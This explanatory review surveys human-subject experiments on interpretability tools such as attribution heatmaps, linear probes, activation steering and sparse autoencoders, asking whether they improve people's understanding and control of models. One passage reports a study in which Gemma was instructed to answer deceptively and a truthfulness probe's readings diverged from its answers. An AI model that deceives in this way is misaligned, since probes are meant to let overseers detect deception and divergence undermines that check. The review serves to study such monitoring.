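# Do tools that expose a model's internals help people understand and control it? The evidence from human studies

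## What do these studies test, and what counts as an improvement?

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, and most people who use one see only the input and the output. An internals-based tool is an interface that displays quantities the network computes in between, or lets people change them. One tool colours the words of a text by how much each affected the answer. Another estimates a chatbot user's age from numbers inside the chatbot, and a third offers a slider that pushes the replies towards a chosen style. These tools are meant to help people understand a model better or get more of what they want from it. Testing whether they do takes an experiment on people, in which researchers compare how well some participants do with the tool and how well others do with written instructions alone, a simpler display or no tool.

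### Activations and the tools that use them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard account of how it does this. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each position in the text. Activations depend on the text, unlike the network's weights, which stay the same from one text to the next. In Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open chatbot model from Meta, each activation holds 5,120 numbers. The layers pass activations along a channel called the residual stream. Each layer adds its own vector to what is already there, and an outsider with access to the model can add one too.

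Feature attribution is the oldest of the four families of tools relevant here. It gives each part of the input a score estimating its contribution to the output, and the scores often appear as a heatmap. A common method uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if one pixel or word changed slightly. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that these scores identify influential inputs but don't show how the model uses them, and that different attribution methods can give quite different heatmaps for the same prediction.

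A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from the model's activations. Researchers collect activations from texts whose property they know, such as the writer's age group, and fit the probe's weights to separate the groups. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) put predictions from probes like these next to a chat window in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. Activation steering changes the activations while the model runs by adding a chosen vector, called the steering vector, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. To get the vector, researchers often average the activations over examples of the behaviour they want and subtract the average over examples of its opposite.

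A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) describes the procedure for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. An encoder turns the activation into feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the rest. People or another language model then label each feature after reading the passages that activate it most.

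### The arithmetic in two dimensions

Suppose an activation h has only two numbers, and a probe for "this user is a beginner" has the weights w = (2, 1). The probe estimates the probability that the user is a beginner as p = sigmoid(w·h). The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. (Real probes usually add a constant to w·h before applying the sigmoid.) For h = (−1, 0.5), w·h = −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so p is about 0.18, or an 18% chance that the user is a beginner.

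Steering with the vector v = (1, 0) replaces h with h + αv. Since w·v = 2, each unit of α adds 2 to the product, and the reading becomes sigmoid(−1.5 + 2α).

| α | h + αv | w·(h + αv) | Probe's reading p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 0.5) | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 1 | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 4 | (3, 0.5) | 6.5 | 0.998 |

The reading passes 0.5 at α = 0.75 and then flattens. Going from α = 2 to α = 4 doubles the push but moves the reading by less than 0.08, so a gauge driven by this probe would look nearly full while the disturbance to the model kept growing. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) found limits to steering in real models. They steered five open models along preferences such as budget against luxury. The text followed α well within a range that differed from model to model, and the quality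 of the writing suffered outside it.

The effect of steering on the probe's reading depends on direction as well as strength. With v = (1, −2), w·v is zero, so the reading stays at 0.18 for every α, even though h and the model's output may have changed a lot. The reverse case, where the reading changes but the output doesn't, causes more trouble in practice. Steering along (1, 0) is certain to raise the reading, but the chatbot may not start writing for beginners, because the later layers may not use the direction the probe picked out.

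*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a probe's reading and a model's behaviour can diverge. The study used a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with the model instructed to answer deceptively. It split the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), then removed groups of features and measured how often the answer flipped. Removing features that both the probe and the model's output depended on flipped the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing a matched set that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing a random set flipped 1%. Yet removing the probe-only set shifted the probe's reading about five times as far as removing the shared set did. This is one probe in one model, but it shows that a large shift in a probe's reading can come with little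 change in the model's answers.

The toy activation (−1, 0.5) also illustrates how an SAE is trained. Training usually minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt activation, z is the list of feature strengths, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values, and λ sets the weight of that sum. An SAE can build this activation from the directions (−1, 0) at strength 1 and (0, 1) at strength 0.5, for a total of 1.5. If its dictionary also contains the direction (−0.89, 0.45), it can use that single feature at strength 1.12. The penalty is lower with the single feature, and a person then has one feature to label instead of two.

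### Faithfulness, understanding and control

People often conflate three claims about these tools: that they are faithful, that they improve users' understanding of the model, and that they improve users' control over it. A tool is faithful if its display matches what the model computes, or if each control changes the property named on its label. It improves understanding if users can predict or diagnose the model's behaviour better with it than without it. It improves control if users get outputs closer to what they wanted, or get them with less effort.

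In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) deleted every negative review containing the word "movie" from a set of film reviews, then trained a classifier on the rest to label reviews as positive or negative. The classifier learned to treat "movie" as a sign of a positive review. On test reviews containing that word, its accuracy fell to 47.5%, no better than chance.

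Suppose a heatmap correctly marks "movie" every time it occurs. The display is faithful, but fewer than 3.3% of the reviews contain the word, so someone who inspects 20 reviews at random has at least an even chance of seeing none of them and learning nothing about the fault. Now suppose the heatmap is a fake that always colours the most common noun in film writing. It carries no information about this classifier, but it still highlights "movie", and a reader who concludes that the word matters will predict the errors better than before. The unfaithful display has improved that reader's understanding of the model without providing any way to change it. Finally, suppose the tool has a slider labelled "ignore the word movie" that actually makes every review a little less likely to count as positive. A user who wants to stop bad reviews from passing as good ones can drag the slider until they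 stop, but will have a false idea of why it worked.

The last two variants are invented, but they illustrate real gaps. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers may locate a mechanism, and even confirm by experiment that it matters, without being able to control the behaviour reliably. They also complain that researchers tend to check whether an explanation is understandable more carefully than whether it is faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations.

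Showing people how a model works can also improve one kind of understanding and worsen another, so a study that measures only the first would miss the harm. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Some saw the formula's actual coefficients, a highly faithful display of how it worked, and others saw only its predictions. People who saw the coefficients of a two-feature formula were better at guessing what it would predict. But people who saw coefficients were worse at correcting the formula when it badly overpriced an unusual apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This difference nearly disappeared when the screen pointed out that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the extra numbers had distracted people from noticing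 it themselves.

### Scores and ratings

Researchers can check whether an explanation is faithful to the model without participants, for example by switching off a component and seeing whether the output changes as much as expected from the component's attribution score. Testing whether a tool helps people understand or control the model requires participants and a way to score their performance.

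The most direct measure of understanding is simulatability, or how well a person predicts the model's output on a new input. Barez and colleagues define an explanation's usefulness as the share of correct predictions with it minus the share without it. If people get 70% right with an explanation and 60% without, its usefulness is ten percentage points.

To test whether people can find a fault in a model, experimenters need to know where it is, so they plant one, as in the film-review classifier. Participants may then have to name the wrong reason behind the model's answers, or pick the sound model from a pair, where guessing is right half the time. They may also suggest repairs, which are scored by how much the model's accuracy improves. Idahl and colleagues argue that studies should also measure speed, because showing people only the faulty cases removes the hardest part of the search.

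Studies can also ask people direct questions about the model. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) used five-option single-choice questions about a model of bicycle demand, so guessing would score 20% on average. The correct answers depended on the model's actual behaviour, and common sense about cycling was not enough to find them. The experiment scored predictions separately from the ability to spot the model's errors, which was sensible given the apartment result.

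To test control, the experimenter needs to know the participant's goal before the session starts. Bo and colleagues had participants rate their preferences from 1 to 10. They then measured where the chatbot's replies fell between two sets of restaurant reviews, such as reviews of cheap and expensive restaurants, and checked whether the replies tracked the ratings. Other studies can count errors, such as replies that break a stated requirement, or measure time. Conversation length alone can understate effort. In the same experiment, one interface tended to produce shorter conversations, but its users had already spent time on a calibration step.

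All of these are performance measures, scored against a known answer or by a judge. Self-report measures are participants' own ratings of trust, satisfaction, understanding or control. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a review of 30 components of such evaluations, which found that trust, understanding, usefulness and performance are related but not interchangeable.

People's sense that they understand an AI can differ from how well they predict its decisions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how correct the explanations of an AI's decisions were and had participants predict those decisions. With fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% correctness, 40% agreed, and at 55% correctness, 37% still did, although predictions had become substantially worse. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy only among participants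 who had fully correct explanations and predicted well. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found only a weak link between satisfaction and test scores. Its participants reported being satisfied even with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but contain no information about the model.

Ratings are still useful for some questions. Asking people is the right way to learn whether they find a display intrusive or would open it again. A feeling of control may be worth having for its own sake, but it is weak evidence of actual control.

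### Designs and a little statistics

In a between-subjects design, each participant is assigned to only one condition. In their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues randomly assigned 1,250 people to five conditions. Everyone who had a model saw the same apartments and the same predictions, and only the presentation of the model differed, so any difference between these groups beyond chance must come from the presentation. They also pre-registered the experiment by publishing their hypotheses before collecting data, so they could not change them to fit the results without readers being able to tell.

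In a within-subjects design, each participant uses every condition, as Bo and colleagues' 14 participants did with four chatbots. Comparing each person's results across conditions largely cancels out differences in skill between people. The drawback is carry-over, because participants who learn how the model behaves from one interface take that knowledge to the next. Randomising the order spreads this problem evenly over the conditions but does not remove it.

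Either design needs a control condition, in which participants do the task without the tool being tested. Otherwise, researchers can't separate the tool's effect from the effect of practice. The choice of control also determines how a difference between conditions can be interpreted.

In a hypothetical study, people predict a model's output on 20 inputs. They average 14 correct with the tool and 12 without it, and the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary, is 4. Cohen's d, the usual measure of effect size, is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, so here it is 2/4 = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Because d has no units, it allows rough comparison between studies that use different tests.

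A 95% confidence interval is a range around the measured difference that shows how precise the measurement is. The procedure that produces it captures the true difference in 95% of repeated studies. With 30 people in each group, the interval here runs from about −0.1 to 4.1 correct predictions. It includes zero, so the result is not "statistically significant" at the usual level. But it also includes a gain of four, so it would be wrong to conclude that the tool does nothing. With 100 people in each group, the interval narrows to between 0.9 and 3.1.

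A within-subjects study can reach the same precision with far fewer people. If people's scores under the two conditions correlate at 0.7, then 30 people who try both give an interval about as narrow as 200 people split into two groups. This is how studies with one or two dozen participants can detect effects. But their effect sizes can be harder to compare, because some researchers divide the average gain by the standard deviation of people's changes instead of the standard deviation of their scores. In this example, that raises d from 0.5 to 0.65 for the same two-point gain.

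## Do attribution maps help people find faults in a model?

### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known evidence that attributions expose faults comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). The researchers deliberately trained a classifier to label almost any animal in snow a wolf, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky with it. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing which patches of each picture had counted most towards its label. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned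 snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

At least 13 students picked up on the snow between the two rounds, too many to put down to chance, but the cause is less certain. Everyone looked at the same pictures twice, and by the second time they had already thought about what the classifier might be using. No comparison group took a second look without the patches. The two errors were also strong hints, and 12 students had noticed the snow before seeing any patches. Nobody judged a sound classifier either, so some of the lost trust may have come from odd-looking patches that would have made people suspicious of any model. The experiment is good evidence that people with some training recognise a shortcut when an explanation shows it to them, but it doesn't show how much the explanation added. A later study of 1,150 people, described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), reused the husky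 task and added a group without explanations and a group with uninformative maps, but it measured how well people predicted the classifier's output rather than whether they found the fault.

The patches came from LIME, a method that changes parts of an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. LIME produces feature attributions from inputs and outputs alone, so it is not strictly an internals-based tool. The gradient maps in later experiments depend on calculations through the network's layers.

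Idahl and colleagues sort debugging experiments into four set-ups, and the husky test is an example of the first.

| Set-up | What participants do | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and trust | Study the predictions and explanations of one faulty model | Naming the wrong reason behind its answers, and distrusting it |
| Model comparison | Study two models that score about equally well, one of them faulty | Choosing the sound one |
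| Identify and improve | Mark features to remove, or correct the explanations | Higher test accuracy after the repair |
| Data contamination | Search the training data for corrupted examples | Corrupted examples found, and accuracy gained by fixing them |

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran studies of the second and third kinds, using classifiers that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One classifier scored 94.0% on posts from its own source but only 57.3% on web pages from elsewhere, because it had learned from message headers and authors' names. Another, trained on cleaned posts, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Crowd workers who saw explanations of a few posts from each classifier usually picked the second, which did better on the web pages, even though the first had the higher score on the usual test. Other workers then deleted from the first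 classifier the words that looked irrelevant. After three rounds of under four minutes each, it did much better on the web pages.

These are performance measures, and the results are encouraging. But every group saw some kind of explanation, so the experiments only compare one explanation with another. Workers who saw only the raw posts might have removed much of the same junk. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study whose participants missed the problems in these posts even after looking at many mistakes. That is some evidence against this possibility, though the earlier study tested different people.

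### When the predictions give the fault away

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether maps help people find several kinds of fault. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of them had some experience of machine learning. Participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of four dog breeds at a time, each with the model's prediction and a map, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They then gave a reason, either from a list of four or in their own words.

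The study used three kinds of map. A Gradient map shows the plain gradient at each pixel. SmoothGrad averages these maps over many noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

One model had no faults. A second was trained on randomly assigned breed labels, and a third had the weights in its last layer replaced with random numbers. In a fourth case, a model with no faults had to label breeds it had never learned. In the training pictures for the last model, each breed always appeared against its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a highway for pugs, so the model could learn to recognize the background instead of the dog.

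The table gives the median rating, with the mean in brackets where the paper reports one.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Learned the backgrounds | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |
| Learned random labels | 1 | 2 (1.31) | 1 (1.94) |

(The paper probably swaps the last two medians in the bottom row, because a median of 2 is impossible with a mean of 1.31 on a scale that starts at 1.) Testers also rejected the model with the random last layer and the one shown unfamiliar breeds, and their ratings of these two models did not differ significantly between maps.

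For the random labels, the random last layer and the unfamiliar breeds, testers mostly cited the model's wrong predictions as their reason and rarely mentioned the maps. Ignoring the maps was sensible, because in all three cases anyone who can tell a pug from a beagle can see that the predictions are wrong. A model trained on ten breeds, for instance, can't correctly name an eleventh. Idahl and colleagues similarly note that ordinary accuracy checks would catch damaged weights without any explanation. The testers' behaviour doesn't tell us what they would do when the predictions look right, so Adebayo and colleagues go too far in concluding that people fail to identify defective models from attributions and rely mainly on predictions.

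Only the background fault tests whether people use the maps when the predictions reveal little about the fault. The researchers showed the model with this fault pictures with the matching backgrounds, where its labels were probably correct. With each of the three maps, most testers now said that the map had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected. Compared with the sound model, the mean rating of the background model was 1.5 points lower with Gradient and 1.8 points lower with SmoothGrad, but 0.2 points higher with Integrated Gradients. The type of map should have made little difference if testers had been ignoring the maps. So people did use them, and two of the three maps led them to rate the faulty model lower. Even then they hesitated, and some still recommended the faulty model.

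The study had no group that saw predictions alone, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the maps and how much came from the pictures themselves, such as those of pugs on highways. The reasons participants gave are also self-reports, and a prepared list may have shaped them. Adebayo and colleagues add that people might rely less on predictions in a field they know nothing about, where they couldn't spot a wrong label.

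### Known and unknown faults

Two years later, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), which shares three authors with the earlier paper, reported a larger study that included the missing comparison. In it, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on a similar scale. A spurious signal is a feature that goes with a label in the training data but has no real connection to it, like the snow behind the wolves. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the models might rely on such signals and didn't tell the other group.

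Some participants saw only predictions, and others saw SmoothGrad maps as well. A third condition used TCAV, in which the user supplies example images of a concept. TCAV fits a linear probe to separate the model's activations on those images from its activations on other images, then measures how strongly the class score responds when the activations move in the probe's direction. A fourth condition showed the training images that most influenced a prediction. The median ratings follow.

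| What people saw | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw only predictions rated the faulty model as highly as the sound one. All three explanations lowered the faulty model's median rating to 3, a statistically significant difference. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical tester was undecided and had not caught the fault. The influential training images also lowered the sound model's median to 3, so they made people warier without helping them tell the models apart.

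The warning lowered the faulty model's median rating only among participants using TCAV, from 3 to 2, and Adebayo and colleagues count this as the one condition in which people rejected that model. But the sound model's median also fell by a point, so the gap between the two stayed the same. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so the warning may have helped more than this suggests. The stronger argument that foreknowledge matters comes from how the tools work.

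A model that estimates bone age from hand X-rays might learn that a hospital's tag in the picture means "pre-puberty". A heatmap can reveal this if the tester requests the map for the pre-puberty class on a tagged X-ray. A tester who suspects the tag will choose such X-rays, but one who doesn't may look only at untagged ones, where the map has no tag to highlight. With TCAV, the tester has to think of "hospital tag" as a concept and collect pictures of it, because the scores for wrist and finger bones don't reveal the problem. The ranking of training images works only if the tester starts from a tagged X-ray and notices that the top-ranked images have tags too.

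People who already suspect a particular fault can therefore check for it directly. Anyone who suspected that the film-review classifier misread "movie" could find every review containing the word with a text search, whereas someone reading reviews at random would need to read about 90 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Attribution maps can fail even when testers know what to look for. When the 2022 study planted a blurred background instead of a tag, the maps failed to highlight it even on pictures that contained it. On an index of visual similarity where 1 means identical, they scored between 0.13 and 0.35 against the correct map, compared with 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag. The maps also tended to highlight the tag in models that did not use it, so a tester who suspected a tag could wrongly conclude that the model relied on it.

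Some repair tools warn people in advance that the model may have faults. In the user study for *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants read an explanation of shortcuts that uses the example of wolves and snow, then mark the concepts that don't belong. This is a reasonable way to collect corrections, but success at it wouldn't show that the same people would have suspected a fault without the warning.

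### Seeing a problem and explaining it away

Users can also see a fault on the screen and not treat it as one. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned over $50,000. Five had charts from SHAP, which gives each input feature a share of the credit for a prediction. Six had a generalised additive model, which makes predictions by adding up one curve per feature, and people can read these curves directly. The researchers had prepared six problems. For example, they changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age.

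Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any expression of doubt counted as a find. The two they found most often could be spotted largely without the charts. Ten people questioned whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight recognised that explanations of 20 misclassified cases were not enough to improve the model. The other four problems were flaws in the data columns, and participants made only 11 of a possible 44 finds. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

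Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw real charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. The rearranged charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but had no significant effect on how ready people thought the model was for deployment or on how many people voiced suspicions. Only about a third of all respondents gave the model a neutral or low rating for deployment, and fewer than 6% could accurately explain the score axis on any of the charts.

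This is good evidence of over-trust, since half the respondents were given wrong charts and most didn't object. It is weaker evidence that the charts did harm, because no one worked without a chart for comparison. Neither model was a neural network, although SHAP scores for a network would look much the same to a reader.

### Would better maps or trained users do better?

A defender of attribution could object that these experiments gave people crude displays and little preparation, and the objection has some merit. In the 2020 dog-breed study, the choice of map alone moved the mean rating of the background model by about a point. The choice of examples matters too. Ribeiro and colleagues used an algorithm to pick posts whose explanations together covered the most important words, and crowd workers were better at both choosing and repairing a classifier with these posts than with random ones.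 This partly solves the search problem. Idahl and colleagues suggest grouping similar heatmaps, so that a person can check a few clusters instead of thousands of individual cases.

Explanations that use named or pictured concepts instead of pixels have had discouraging results so far. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants did not seem to care whether a concept-based explanation showed that an AI had used the background of a scene. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that finds concepts automatically, so that the tester doesn't have to guess the fault. It cuts images into segments and treats these as candidate concepts, but it isolated the planted tag in only 25% of examples and failed on stripes and blur. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanations may carry enough information to detect unknown spurious signals. Its evidence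 is a metric that can show the information is there, but not that a person would notice it.

Kaur and colleagues found that people with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. The analysis was exploratory, and the participants differed in many other ways, so experience may not be the cause. Most of the testers in the 2020 dog-breed study also had machine learning experience, and they still wavered over the background fault. Knowledge of the subject may matter more than experience with machine learning. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of detection methods, notes that it is hard to tell spurious features from relevant ones without subject knowledge. It describes radiologists using heatmaps to check whether a model of lung images was relying on arrows or on the markers that tell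 left from right. None of these studies tested whether training helps by training a random half of its participants and comparing them with the rest.

A more recent approach lets people test what the map suggests. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine learning researchers and engineers a tool for debugging CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A sparse autoencoder split CLIP's activations into components, which the tool ranked by their contribution to a prediction. Participants worked first with the ranking alone, then with sliders that could switch a component off or double it. In one task, CLIP's prediction followed the words written across a picture rather than the object in it. In the other, swapping a man for a woman shifted the predicted job towards a lower-status one.

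All eight participants corrected the predictions in both tasks, in 2.1 attempts on average for the first and 1.5 for the second. One fixed the first fault on the fourth attempt without having recognised it or found the component responsible, and only one understood how the slider scaled a component. Because everyone succeeded, success rates can't show whether one tool works better than another, as Labarta and colleagues acknowledge. Participants always used the sliders after they had studied the case, and both faults were visible in the pictures. One participant asked for a problem that they couldn't have worked out on their own. Each fix applied to a single image, and three participants pointed out that it might not work for others.

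None of these experiments asked people to use an attribution map to find a fault in a chatbot, and that task would be harder in at least one respect. A map explains one output, such as a breed label. A chatbot that writes 200 tokens in answer to a 500-token prompt makes 200 predictions, and tracing each of them back to the prompt produces 100,000 scores. People already fail at choosing what to look at among a few thousand film reviews, and they would face the same problem within a single reply.

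## Do attributions help people predict a model or know when to trust it?

Predicting what a model will do with a new input, and following it only when it is right, are broader tests of understanding than finding a planted fault. Attributions helped people in a few of the best-known experiments on this and made no clear difference in most. Those experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and used classifiers and pricing formulas that are tiny compared with current models. Studies and reviews from 2025 and 2026 are no more encouraging.

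### Testing predictions without giving away the answer

If a simulatability test shows people an input with its explanation and asks what the model answered, they may be able to read the answer off the explanation, because many explanations contain it. LIME's display, for example, can include the probability the model gives to its prediction. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes the extreme case, a map that encodes only the prediction. Everyone who saw it would score 100% without learning how the model works.

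Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this by explaining one set of inputs and testing people on another. Their "forward" test has four steps:

1. People study 16 inputs with the correct labels and the model's predictions, but no explanations.
2. They predict the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the first set.
3. They study the first 16 inputs again, this time with explanations.
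4. They predict the outputs for the new inputs a second time, again without explanations.

The effect of the explanations is the accuracy in step 4 minus the accuracy in step 2. Hase and Bansal also ran a "counterfactual" test, in which people see an input and the model's prediction, then predict the model's output for an edited version of that input. In the second round, they also see an explanation of the original prediction. The explanation can stay on the screen because it describes the original input, not the edited one.

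Participants could also predict the model's outputs well by ignoring the model and judging the inputs themselves. Hase and Bansal's film-review classifier was right about 81% of the time, so anyone who judged every review correctly would agree with it about 81% of the time. They therefore chose test inputs on which the model was wrong half the time, which lowers the accuracy of that strategy to 50%.

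Colin and colleagues point out that Hase and Bansal's participants always worked without explanations first, so some of any improvement could come from practice. Colin and colleagues instead put people with and without explanations in separate groups, and gave another group a placebo map. They made this map without using the model, marking the parts of a picture that stand out to the eye.

### Where predictions improved

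Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two neural networks. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether someone earned over $50,000.

The study compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction, such as the presence of a certain word. Prototype shows a known example that the network represents similarly. Decision Boundary changes the input step by step until the prediction flips, and Composite combines the other four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence margins. Without explanations, people averaged 62.7% accuracy on reviews and 70.7% on census records.

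| Method | Film reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on census records has an interval that excludes zero. When Hase and Bansal regrouped the same answers by type of test, Prototype also showed a significant gain of 9.5 points in the counterfactual test. These are two significant results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one, so neither is strong evidence. The other methods may also have helped, because their intervals are wide. Composite's effect on film reviews, for example, could be anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 15. Practice probably didn't raise scores much, since it should have raised them in every row and several rows show almost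 no change.

Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they got the answer right. In one failure, the network had labelled a review of a "bittersweet" film positive, and Anchor gave that word as the reason. The edited review used "teary" instead, which Anchor's rule did not cover, so an accurate explanation of the first label was useless for predicting the second. Only 7 of 13 answers were right after people had seen explanations, and no method improved on the first round.

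Colin and colleagues, whose study of 1,150 people reused the husky task, got clearer results with pictures. The first of their three tasks used huskies and wolves, the second used two plant families whose leaves are hard for a layperson to tell apart, and the third used red foxes and kit foxes, which the model often confused. About 240 crowd workers per task passed the screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five new pictures with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on seven others. They could look back at the studied pictures during the test.

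They tested the three gradient methods from the dog-breed studies and three others. Gradient × Input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. Occlusion covers patches of the picture and records how much the score drops. Grad-CAM uses activations and gradients from a late layer to draw a coarse map. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the last of the three rounds.

| What people saw while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
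|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Placebo map | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| Gradient × Input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Over all three rounds, people shown Grad-CAM, Occlusion or SmoothGrad maps did better on the huskies than people shown no explanation, a comparison the original husky experiment lacked. On the leaves, Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped. No method helped on the foxes. The placebo group did about as well as the group without explanations on the first two tasks, so the gains there did not come from simply having a colourful image to look at.

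### Knowing where to look but not what to look for

Colin and colleagues suggest that the fox maps failed because a map shows which part of the image the model uses but not which feature of that part matters. If the model relies on the background, a map that highlights the snow gives people nearly all the information they need. If it relies on the ears, people still have to work out whether the shape, size or colour matters, and the ears of the two kinds of fox look much alike. Using an automatic measure of visual similarity, the researchers found that the maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This fits their explanation, but there were only three tasks, and the fox task could differ from the others in some other way.

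A newer experiment, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, uses patterns that are as simple as possible. Participants saw a jagged curve with one stretch highlighted and predicted whether a simulated AI would call it Class A or Class B. A peak in that stretch meant A, and a valley meant B. The heatmap could stay visible during the test without revealing the answer because it marked the location, not the direction. Similar peaks and valleys elsewhere made the right stretch hard to find without help.

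The 51 participants who saw perfectly placed heatmaps averaged 69% correct, where guessing would give 50%. Twenty-three of them scored at least 80%, but many of the others stayed close to chance even after 20 practice trials with feedback. Only 12 of the 23 could state the rule, and nine described a wrong one. When the researchers shifted the highlight so that it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of the right stretch, average accuracy was 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5%. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* had no group without heatmaps, so it didn't measure how much the good ones helped. But it does show that many people can't work out a rule from a correct highlight, even when the rule depends only on whether the stretch is a peak or a valley.

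### Changing a prediction instead of guessing it

To predict a model's output, people have to weigh everything in the input, which may be too hard after only a few examples. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) added a task that people can do with partial knowledge. In the study, 173 crowd workers read hotel reviews and guessed whether a classifier had labeled each one genuine or fake. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence. They could, for instance, replace "My husband and I" with "We", but could not change what the review said about the stay. The classifier's confidence updated as they typed, so they could test their ideas immediately.

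Each person edited 20 reviews with highlighted words and 10 without, alternating between the two so that they did not have to remember everything until the end. Comparison groups never saw highlights. One classifier was linear and added up a weight for each word, and the other was BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Both were nearly 90% accurate, while people are about 60% accurate on this task.

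No explanation improved people's guesses, which were right 53% to 61% of the time in every group. The groups did differ in how much their edits lowered BERT's confidence. The table gives the average drop in percentage points.

| What people saw during training | Highlights visible | Highlights removed |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| LIME | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 16.5 | 10.4 |
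| Word weights from a linear imitation of BERT | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| The same weights, plus lists of the strongest words | 29.9 | 23.6 |

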